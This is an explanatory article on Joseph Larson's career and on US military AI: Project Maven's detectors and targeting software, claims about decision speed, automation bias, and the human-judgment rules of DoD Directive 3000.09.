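# Joseph Larson on battlefield AI and human judgment in war

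## Joseph Larson's career and the public record of his views

Joseph P. Larson III is an American lawyer, Marine Corps Reserve intelligence officer and technology executive who has worked on military artificial intelligence since 2016. He helped start and later ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first applied computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to drone footage. From 2022 to early 2024 he led the Algorithmic Warfare directorate of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He now heads OpenAI's government business.

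Larson's views on battlefield AI matter mainly because he has bought, run and sold such systems. He knows from the inside how the Pentagon adopts software, but he also has a stake in the matter, having spent years at companies that earn more when the Pentagon adopts it. The public record of his opinions is thin. Much of it is audio, video or a few sentences that a reporter picked out of a longer talk, so it is easy to credit him with views that belong to an employer or a colleague.

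### From Iraq to Project Maven, 2001–2019

Larson has served in the Marine Corps Reserve since July 2001, according to The Org's *Joseph Larson*. Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*, a speaker page from his first years at Maven, lists combat deployments including the initial invasion of Iraq and service with a counterterrorism task force. He earned a law degree from Stanford, in 2010 according to the school and in 2009 according to The AI Conference's *Joe Larson* (2023). He practised antitrust and bankruptcy law at the firm Sidley Austin.

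He also worked at Palantir, which sells data software to defence and intelligence agencies, but accounts of his job there differ. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists him as head of AI policy and strategy, as does an older Potomac Officers Club page, *Joe Larson*. The club's *Joseph Larson* page gives his title as "Deployment Strategist". Stanford's page fits that title better, since it lists his civilian job before 2016 as strategist at an unnamed Silicon Valley software company. He may have held both titles at different times, but none of these biographies gives dates for his time at Palantir.

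In 2016 Larson returned to active duty in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, where Stanford Law School says he led the office's first working group on AI. The group took its recommendations to the deputy secretary of defense, who turned the group into the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the formal name of Project Maven. According to the national security publication Lawfare, the programme officially began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary Robert Work approved it. Larson's biographies date his Maven post from 2016 because Maven grew out of the working group.

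Larson stayed as deputy chief until 2019. The chief was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. *Project Maven* (2026), W. W. Norton's summary of a history by the journalist Katrina Manson, names Cukor as the team's leader. Larson did not found Maven alone, nor did he make all of its later choices.

Larson had nothing to sell while he was on active duty, but as a founder of Maven he had an interest in its success. He also has a commercial link to the project. In its summary, Norton credits Maven with having "supercharged the growth of Palantir", Larson's former employer. None of the accounts of his career connects him with the award of that work to Palantir.

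### Between government and industry, 2019–2026

Larson next became head of business operations at Tulco Labs, a private equity firm that applied machine learning to heavily regulated industries. Tulco had a commercial interest in spreading the technology but, as far as his biographies show, not in supplying weapons. He then became a senior director at Anduril Industries, a weapons maker. Arena Magazine's *Principals Trae Stephens* describes Anduril's founding idea as mass-producing low-cost autonomous systems instead of building a few expensive platforms. Larson worked there on battle management, intelligence and surveillance, and "joint all-domain command and control". Anduril stood to gain from the last of these, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

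In 2021 he went back to Maven, this time as chief. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, had hired him as a "highly qualified expert", a category for outside specialists, and lent him to the under secretary's office.

In June 2022 Larson became the first deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare, the head of the CDAO directorate. Brandi Vincent reported in *Joe Larson, Pentagon’s algorithmic warfare chief, resigning from CDAO* that the office credited him with three projects when he left: Alpha-1, which it called an "AI scaffolding" initiative; Task Force Lima, a group set up to study generative AI; and Project Harbinger, which developed machine learning to detect sounds. MeriTalk's *DoD’s Deputy CDAO Algorithmic Warfare Chief Stepping Down* carried the same praise. It is a farewell notice and gives no figures on how well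 the projects performed. As an official, Larson had no product to sell, but he did have his directorate's budget and reputation to defend.

His resignation took effect on 1 February 2024. On 9 April, *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), a podcast episode from the defence-software company Second Front, introduced him as senior vice president and chief of staff at Anduril. Wash100's *Joseph Larson* (2026), the citation for a government-contracting award, and The Org both give his title as senior vice president of national security operations. Anduril's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to $2.2 billion, according to Arena Magazine.

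Larson moved to OpenAI in July 2025, according to both Wash100 and The Org. A month earlier, OpenAI had gathered its public-sector work into a unit called OpenAI for Government, whose offerings include custom models for national security. The launch came with a Pentagon pilot contract worth up to $200 million, according to Defence Industry Europe's *OpenAI signs $200 million deal with Pentagon and launches new government-focused division*. Larson's job is to win and keep government customers, including the military. Ryan Lovelace (2025) noted in the *Washington Times* that Anduril had announced joint work with OpenAI on defence against drones in December 2024. Larson was at Anduril at the time, but none of his biographies links him to the deal.

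Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director* reported that Larson joined the board of Arkenstone Defense in July 2026 while remaining at OpenAI. ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director* explains that Arkenstone handles payroll, personnel security, contracting support and accreditation for companies that want to sell to the US government. Larson said in his statement on the appointment that the next generation of defence capability "will come from commercial companies". That may well be right, but Arkenstone also has a commercial interest in the claim, because its market grows as more commercial firms enter defence.

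### Decision advantage and the steps to a strike

The Pentagon's stated aim for military AI is decision advantage, the ability to make better decisions faster than an opponent. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, called it the department's "main reason" for bringing AI into operations when she launched a new AI strategy on 2 November 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US DoD updates approach to the threats and benefits of AI* (2023). The statement is from Hicks, not from Larson, who was running Algorithmic Warfare at the time.

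"Better" and "faster" are separate claims, and speed is much easier to measure. The Maven Smart System is Palantir-built software that puts sensor data, AI detections and target lists on one screen for military staffs. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That figure measures pace, not how many of the targets were the right ones. A force that decides faster than its enemy but makes worse decisions does not have decision advantage in the sense just defined.

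To see where AI saves time, it helps to split the path from sensor to strike into steps. Soldiers have their own shorthand for it, such as the "finding, fixing, and finishing" that appears in The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don’t Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*. A fuller division has six steps:

1. Collect: a drone, satellite or radio receiver gathers images or signals.
2. Detect: an analyst or an algorithm picks out something of possible interest, such as a vehicle in a video frame.
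3. Identify: analysts work out what the object is and whose it is, so that a rocket launcher is not confused with a farm lorry.
4. Decide: a commander weighs the target's value, the law and the danger to civilians, and chooses whether to strike and with what.
5. Act: a crew, or a weapon on its own, carries out the strike.
6. Assess: analysts check what the strike hit and whether the job is done.

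Maven's first algorithms worked on the second step. According to Lawfare, they picked out objects such as people and vehicles in drone footage. Identification requires much more, since correctly labeling an object "vehicle" doesn't establish who is driving it.

Speeding up one step also puts more pressure on the next. Suppose an officer reviews 16 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, which allows 30 minutes for each. If software produces ten times as many proposals and nothing else changes, the officer has three minutes for each. The officer still approves every strike, but with much less thought. Whether that matters depends on whether the software also gathers, in seconds, the evidence the officer used to search for, or only proposes more targets.

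A decision-support system, such as the Maven Smart System, is software that informs or recommends a human decision but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. They differ in whether a person or the system takes the fifth step, so the first four steps can use a great deal of AI without involving an autonomous weapon. The Cipher Brief makes this point about Manson's history of Maven, describing it as a story of bureaucracy, software and contractors rather than of machines choosing whom to kill.

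A human is "in the loop" when a weapon system cannot strike until that person approves the particular action. If the system can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, the human is "on the loop". An example is a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles but that a sailor can switch off. The sailor can stop a mistake only if there is time to see it and react, and a fast missile may leave only a few seconds. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force as its test, rather than either phrase. This is not the same as requiring a human to approve each strike.

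Larson's employers have worked on both decision support and autonomous weapons. Maven and Palantir's software support decisions, while Anduril builds autonomous systems. OpenAI's models are general-purpose, so their role depends on what a customer connects them to. Readers therefore need to know when Larson made a remark about "AI" in war to tell what kind of system he meant.

### Talks and interviews

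The known public appearances run as follows. No full transcript of any talk from 2023 onwards has come to light.

- 2017–2019, undated: Stanford Law School listed him as a conference speaker while he was Maven's deputy chief. Only the biography survives.
- 2020: between his two periods at Maven, Larson gave interviews about military AI. An undated podcast probably belongs to the same years. Guy Snodgrass, in *Episode 12 AI Strategy*, of *Holding the Line*, had him explain the national security reasoning behind the Pentagon's pursuit of AI. A short description is in print and the rest is audio. Snodgrass introduced him as a retired lieutenant colonel, whereas later biographies have him still serving, as a colonel.
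- 2023: he spoke for the CDAO on a panel at Google Cloud Next, a trade conference. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI* (2023) quotes him at some length and points to a recording.
- 2023: at the AI Conference he talked with Brian Raymond, founder of the company Unstructured, about the Pentagon's history with machine learning. The organisers list a video.
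- 9 April 2024: he appeared on Second Front's podcast *All Quiet* as an Anduril executive. There is a recording, with a printed description that names topics but quotes nothing from him.
- September 2025: he spoke for OpenAI at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit. Quotations survive in DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025), on what institutions need before they adopt AI and on the security of AI agents.
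- 22 January 2026: OpenAI announced a partnership with the contractor Leidos. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Leidos partner to deploy AI for federal agency missions* quotes an interview with him. ASDNews' *Leidos, OpenAI Deploying AI to Transform Federal Operations* (2026) has his line from the press release, a form in which the executive's words are often the work of a communications team.
- 26 February 2026: he gave a keynote on AI infrastructure at the Potomac Officers Club's GovCon Executive Leadership Summit. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive* (2026) reports it with quotations. Wash100 gives the date as 28 February, but that was a Saturday, and GovCon Wire's report has him speaking on a Thursday. The earlier date also appears in the announcement, GovCon Wire's *Potomac Officers Club Books OpenAI and Anthropic Leaders*.
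- 21 July 2026: Arkenstone published his written statement on joining its board.

ContentEngine's *Govini to Convene Senior Leaders at 2026 Defense Software & Data Summit* lists Larson among the speakers, but no remarks from that event are public so far. CSIS has published a biography that identifies him as an OpenAI executive, but no CSIS event, recording or transcript with him has surfaced.

Some sources are better evidence of Larson's views than others. A recording preserves the question he was answering and any qualification he added, while a news report usually omits both. The 2026 trade coverage is also friendly to him. Executive Mosaic, the company behind the Wash100 award, owns the club that hosted his keynote, and an Executive Mosaic staff writer covered his Arkenstone appointment for ExecutiveBiz.

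Statements by Larson's colleagues also need careful attribution. In April 2026, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, endorsed "appropriate human judgment" in defence uses of AI, a phrase close to the Pentagon's standard (Nextgov, *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*, 2026). Larson's published quotations from his OpenAI years are mostly about adoption, infrastructure, security and trust.

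## Project Maven and the speed of intelligence and targeting, 2016–2022

By 2016 the US military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe a team of five who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites pose the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the imagery company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to get through one day of the company's images.

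Maven used software to do the first pass of analysis. In mid-2017 Drew Cukor said he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The project focused first on 38 classes of object, especially those that mattered in the fight against Islamic State.

Larson was Cukor's deputy at the time. The surviving explanations of Maven's purpose come from Cukor and Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed the programme. No record shows how far Larson agreed with them.

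### From labelled footage to a box on a screen

To train a detector of this kind, people first draw a box around each object in old footage and label it as a truck, a person or a building. Engineers then adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its boxes and labels for these frames come close to the human ones. On new video, the network produces a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it detects. The analyst sees the box on top of the video and judges whether the label is right.

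The team had a lot of trouble with labelling. Manson told The Wire China that years of stored video proved unusable. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who worked inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Maven then hired commercial firms. In OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), recorded in November 2017, Shanahan said that four start-ups given the same data had produced four different algorithms, not all of them suited to drone video. He planned to field imperfect software and improve it over three rounds. He also wanted to link each box drawn around an object to a position on the ground, since targeting needs coordinates.

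Someone also has to choose how confident the network must be before a box appears. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one hides from the analyst objects that the network found but scored as doubtful. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, though better training can reduce both.

### The first deployment, in Somalia

Maven sent its first algorithms to special operations forces in Somalia at the end of 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software processed each video frame separately, so the box marking a truck flickered on and off when the truck was detected in one frame and missed in the next. It also flagged everything in view and worked poorly with the older systems on the base. The operators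 found it useless and disconnected it. In Manson's words, it "may as well have been in a closet" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

Shanahan had expected a different problem. He told OTH that for the first couple of months the algorithms would probably track objects perfectly well while analysts kept staring at the screen out of habit.

Maven then sent someone who knew the work of watching drone video. This person worked alongside the analysts, persuaded them to try the software again and helped them tune it. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a detection with an open box or a solid blob, because a blob could hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, according to Kraus, more than half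 of Maven's detections were wrong.

A detector with that error rate can still be useful to an analyst who treats each box as a reason to look again, because a false alarm takes only a glance to check and a gunman who goes unnoticed can kill someone. The same error rate would be intolerable if the detections were used as a list of targets to bomb.

Good results in one place also did not carry over to another. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. Detection dropped sharply again in the snow of Ukraine. Retraining on new images raised the scores again, but it took time.

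Manson said the team also struggled to define good performance because it had no baseline for human analysts. One comparison comes from tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent.

### From detections to target lists

Besides software that drew boxes around objects on a video feed, Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a detected object and get its coordinates. He had hoped that Google, which supplied some of Maven's early algorithms, would build the map. Google employees protested against the work in 2018, and the company let its contract end in 2019. Cukor turned to Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System.

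The software combines feeds that used to sit on separate terminals. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The software shows AI detections and the positions of friendly forces on one map. To pursue a detection, an operator clicks on it, which moves it to a target board with a column for each stage of the decision. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to target to rank the aircraft or launchers that could make the strike. A user picks one, orders the strike and checks the damage on the same screen.

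That description fits the system officials demonstrated in 2026, but the Army was trying out the basic sequence by the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts a test in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

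Three years earlier, Cukor had said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". But the soldiers in North Carolina were making the final decision on targets that software had first proposed. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI for targeting.

She told Hendrix that the people developing the system counted six points in their decision cycle at which a human took part. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The final decision to strike stayed with a commander. Her count rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024.

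### Larson's two interviews of June 2020

Larson had left Maven by the time of the tank test. In June 2020 he gave two interviews, each about an hour long, to the podcast *Holding the Line*. The co-host, Mark Solomons, asked whether AI would take his job. *Episode 12* (Snodgrass, 2020), published on 2 June, covers why the Pentagon wants AI. *Episode 13* (Snodgrass, 2020), published a week later, covers what any organisation can learn about putting AI into use and which pitfalls it should avoid.

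No transcript of either interview has turned up, and the published descriptions list topics without giving Larson's answers. They do not mention targeting, automation bias or any measured gain in speed. In the first description, the podcast calls Maven an intelligence programme that uses AI to categorise video quickly, but it does not quote Larson saying so. The arguments about speed below therefore come from other people.

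### How much faster, and who measured it

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people. Many consider the Iraq cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, the most efficient in US military history.

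Probasco set out to explain how the Army and its contractors built the system, not to test it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps supplied data and was a formal partner in the project. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had worked with Cukor on an early Maven display, was also a formal partner.

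Her paper does not define "performance" or give error rates for either team. The teams also worked in very different settings, the Iraq cell in a real war and the corps in exercises that ended, at most, with live fire at practice targets. The result is good evidence that a small staff can now do work that once took a very large one, but it does not show that the small staff chooses targets equally well.

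Other sources repeat the comparison without adding a second measurement. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), used it in a speech in May 2025, and CSET restated it in a 2026 follow-up that cites Probasco.

Whitworth's one new result came from a recent exercise in which, he said, one targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). He did not give the exact times, the number of trials or the cell's error rate. His agency was also responsible for the Maven tool he was praising.

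Manson gives a third set of figures from an unnamed NGA official, who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with her, describes the same 1,000 and 5,000 as targets the system could "process". Processing a target might mean only looking at it, which is very different from being able to hit it. Neither version includes an error rate.

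### Stanley's case that workflow was the bottleneck

Cameron Stanley, who later led Maven and now heads the CDAO, argued at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that better AI was not the main source of these gains. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has the transcript. He said Maven began with the hypothesis that giving troops AI would be enough. The team built good detectors and installed them wherever it could, but this solved the problem of only one person in a long chain.

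During an exercise with the 18th Airborne Corps, Stanley's team saw whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides in an operations centre. Staff were moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Stanley concluded that "the real issue is workflow," and connecting those systems took seven years.

A simple example shows why he could be right. Suppose a strike takes three hours from first image to impact, and an analyst spends 20 minutes of that finding the object. A perfect, instant detector would still leave two hours and 40 minutes. To cut the total to minutes, the other steps would have to get faster too. In 2017, Shanahan told OTH that AI would speed up observing and making sense of a situation, but that deciding and acting might or might not get faster.

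CSET found something similar in two other military processes, ammunition resupply and daily air sortie planning. In both, the main obstacle was getting access to data that units kept in their own slides and spreadsheets, rather than writing the software.

Stanley was speaking at a vendor's event about a product his office was deploying, so his praise for the Maven Smart System deserves somewhat less weight. His criticism of Maven's original idea is more credible, because he was admitting that his own programme had started from a mistake. The criticism also affects how to interpret the speed figures, because if much of the gain comes from putting everything on one screen, a targeting cell could become many times faster even with a mediocre detector.

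### Seventy-two seconds per decision

Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to use the system to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. Whitworth repeated that figure. Neither claims that the same 20 people would reach this goal.

If 20 people made 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, they would have 72,000 seconds of working time between them (20 × 3,600), or 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That figure is generous, because it assumes that all 20 do nothing except judge targets. If two people had to check each decision, each would have 36 seconds.

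The obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that this bias can persist even when people have contradictory evidence. She argues that putting a human in the loop therefore creates a false sense of security. With 72 seconds per target, people may not have time to find such evidence. One officer described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

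But people do not always defer to the software. The operators in Somalia unplugged it, and Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Both groups had enough time and experience to notice the problem. Nobody has reported reaching 1,000 decisions an hour, so there are no reports of how soldiers behave at that rate.

Defenders of faster sorting reply that the average is misleading because some decisions need more time than others. Shanahan said he wanted to give analysts time back for hard problems and for considering contrary views. Kahn similarly argues for leaving technical detail to machines so that people can concentrate on larger choices, including whether a strike complies with the laws of war. She also points out that human intervention can make things worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands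 off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the takeoff more safely.

The numbers can support this reply. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases are easy and take 20 seconds each. Those take 18,000 seconds in total, which leaves 54,000 for the 100 hard cases, or nine minutes each. That is a far more reasonable use of the hour than spending 72 seconds on every case.

Sorting cases this way works only if the easy ones are easy. If one in 100 of the cases the software labels easy is actually difficult, nine difficult decisions get 20 seconds each. A hasty dismissal may let an enemy vehicle escape, while a hasty approval may kill the wrong people. A sensible design would therefore allow quick dismissals and slow down approvals, but the officer's "Accept. Accept. Accept." suggests that people were approving the software's conclusions quickly too.

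The catapult comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a flight computer performs the same manoeuvre on the same type of aircraft each time, whereas a target detector may face new terrain and an enemy that is trying to hide. Maven's record in the Philippines suggests that sorting would be least reliable at the start of a war in an unfamiliar place, which is when commanders would most want speed. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether fast decisions are properly vetted would require the military to disclose how long people spend on each one and how many sources they use to check a target.

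## Human judgment, ethics rules and fielding, 2022–2024

When Larson took over the Algorithmic Warfare directorate in June 2022, two sets of Pentagon rules were relevant to the systems he was helping to field. The DoD AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, cover all of the department's AI, including software that only sorts video. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, covers weapons with autonomous functions. Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version, which took effect on 25 January 2023.

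### The five principles

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) restates the principles, each in a sentence of general language. For a detector that marks vehicles in drone video, they would demand something like this:

- Responsible: people answer for the results. An officer who strikes a truck because the software marked it cannot blame the software.
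- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. Testers might check whether the detector mistakes farm vehicles for military ones more often in one region than in another.
- Traceable: the people involved understand the system and can audit it. Engineers would record the training footage and software version, so that an investigator could work out why a box appeared on the wrong truck.
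- Reliable: the system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing covers them for as long as it is in service. A detector that passed its tests over desert would need new ones before it went to the jungle.
- Governable: people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The operators in Somalia who unplugged Maven's first algorithms had at least this much.

None of the five principles sets an error rate. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the CDAO to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements." Larson's published remarks do not show what part his directorate played in that work or how far the work progressed.

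### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. It applies to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has already selected. A homing missile fired at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous.

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the revised directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it deliberately leaves out the phrase "human in the loop". On his reading, an informed person must decide to use force before it happens, but that person can be a commander who authorises a whole mission, and nobody has to approve each shot.

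His example is Phalanx, a Gatling gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it engages the threats by itself. Humans exercise judgment when the commander decides to authorise the system and when the sailor decides to switch it to automatic.

Horowitz complains that senior defence leaders still talk about a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, correctly told technology companies in February 2024 that the policy was "not that there needs to be a human in the loop", according to The Washington Times (2024). For nuclear weapons, however, a separate 2022 policy does commit to keeping a human in the loop.

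The directive's testing rules apply to every weapon it covers. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. After fielding, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for new tests. The required standard is "sufficient confidence", and the goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive quantifies neither and leaves minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering.

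Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development (the stage after prototyping) and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, they mostly check the design and plans, including how the weapon will avoid hitting things that are not targets. Before fielding, they require completed realistic tests, trained operators, a monitoring scheme and a full legal review.

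Larson had no vote in these reviews. The CDAO has a seat on the working group that advises the reviewers, but it does not approve weapons.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
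- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The two defensive exemptions apply only if an operator supervises the weapon and it targets objects, not people. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for any weapon. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules.

The directive excludes mines, unarmed drones and cyber tools, among other things. When the revision came out, Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). The last exclusion is any system that is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover decision-support software as long as it stays separate from a weapon.

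### A vehicle detector and a drone that picks its own target

A detector like Maven's runs on a computer in an operations centre and flags vehicles for an analyst. The software cannot release a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply and no under secretary has to review it. The ethical principles do apply, and the law of war governs any strike that follows.

Engineers might build the same detector, perhaps with identical code, into an armed drone, where it would point out possible targets to the crew. The testing rules would then cover the detector, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators". The drone would still not need senior review, because a person selects each target.

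The directive treats a drone that picks its own target very differently, as an autonomous weapon that needs approval before development and again before fielding. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a valley for two hours and attack any tank of a certain model. Under the directive, the commander has not chosen the target, though he may feel that he has. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count.

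The reviewers would want evidence that the weapon stays in the valley, stops after two hours and can tell a tank from a tractor when the enemy uses decoys. Its operators would need a clear procedure for turning it off. If it passes, it can attack five tanks without anyone approving any of the strikes. Sending it into a city later, or using it to hunt people, would probably mean repeating both reviews, because the directive requires them when the setting or the targets change substantially.

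A detector that feeds a target board could influence far more strikes than one drone ever will, though it makes sense to scrutinize the drone most closely because no person reviews its choice of target before it explodes. Automation bias can weaken human review of the detector's output, and under the directive a decision counts as human even if it took ten seconds. Senator Ruben Gallego raised this gap in a June 2026 letter to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, asking how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026).

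There is a reasonable case for excluding such software from the senior reviews, because almost any map or database can help someone choose a target, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review them all. This is a much weaker reason to exempt software built specifically to propose targets from the directive's testing rules.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague to bind

The directive defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection" but not "appropriate", so a commander who approves every shot and one who launches a drone and leaves it unsupervised could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

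Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make these weapons easier to develop. Experts who welcomed the revision similarly told Breaking Defense that it added a flowchart and an advisory group to help developers through the process, but no major new limits.

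The Pentagon replies that the right form of control depends on the weapon and the setting. Horowitz, who set out this argument in full after leaving government, gives several examples. An air-to-air missile with an AI seeker cannot be called back, so the judgment has to come from the commander who authorises force and the person who launches it. A future drone aircraft might hunt enemy bombers by itself, with the commander who sent it answerable for what it does. An autonomous tank would need much closer supervision because it could meet many kinds of target and terrain. As a rule of thumb, he argues, autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

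He adds that the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners against these weapons prefer. In his view, the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

Horowitz is defending his own office's work, but the cases are fairly persuasive. A rule that a person must approve each shot would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, which exists because people are too slow to do the job. But the cases don't show that the standard would ever stop a weapon. Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should already be able to meet. While still in office, he called getting a weapon through them a "huge bureaucratic lift", according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). The directive may slow a programme considerably without ruling anything out, and Horowitz said at the same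 event that it prohibits no type of system.

Past decisions could settle this, but none are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the 2012 version. After the revision, a reporter asked Mara Karlin, then acting under secretary for policy, whether any had done so since. She had nothing to report, according to DefenseScoop's *Ukraine is ‘extraordinary laboratory’ for military AI, senior DOD official says*. The reviews may be secret, or developers may have stuck to designs that avoid them.

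No public statement by Larson about the directive or its standard has come to light.

### Larson on generative AI

Larson spoke most clearly about fielding when discussing generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. On a panel at Google Cloud Next in 2023, he called it a "technology that leaked from the laboratory" and said the department needed to move fast to prepare for it. He warned of "enormous risks of the technology being misapplied, misused and misunderstood", and described its benefits as "unrealized and unproved". DefenseScoop quoted the remarks, which were about everyday work in a very large organisation and did not mention weapons.

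The word "leaked" points to a real problem for the Pentagon. Companies had already released chatbots to the public, so staff could start using one before anybody in the department had tested it. The department normally researches, validates and tests a technology before deploying it. DefenseScoop, rather than Larson, called generative AI a major disruption to that sequence.

Chatbots are also harder to test than Maven's detectors were. Testers could count a detector's errors because it either found a truck or missed it. A chatbot might summarise a report, draft an order or invent a source, and no complete list of right answers exists to score it against. This makes it awkward to apply the "reliable" principle, which depends on someone having already defined what the system is for. Larson said the goals of Task Force Lima, which his directorate chaired, included finding valuable uses for the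 models and working out how to measure them.

Hicks had created the task force a few weeks earlier, on 10 August 2023. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave it the aim of "responsible fielding". It was to speed up promising projects and find ways to protect against the risks. The memo describes its role as giving guidance and recommendations to other policy bodies, and mentions no power to forbid a tool. According to The Washington Times, Hicks told reporters that year that the department had found more than 180 uses where generative AI could add value, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical rules.

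Larson was impatient to prepare for AI but cautious about its benefits. These attitudes are reasonably consistent, since an organisation can study a tool quickly and still field it slowly. In his surviving remarks, however, he did not say what evidence would be enough to field one. He also asked technology companies to advise the department on the wider effects of generative AI, not only on their products. These companies know the technology best, but they also have a financial interest in advising the department to buy it.

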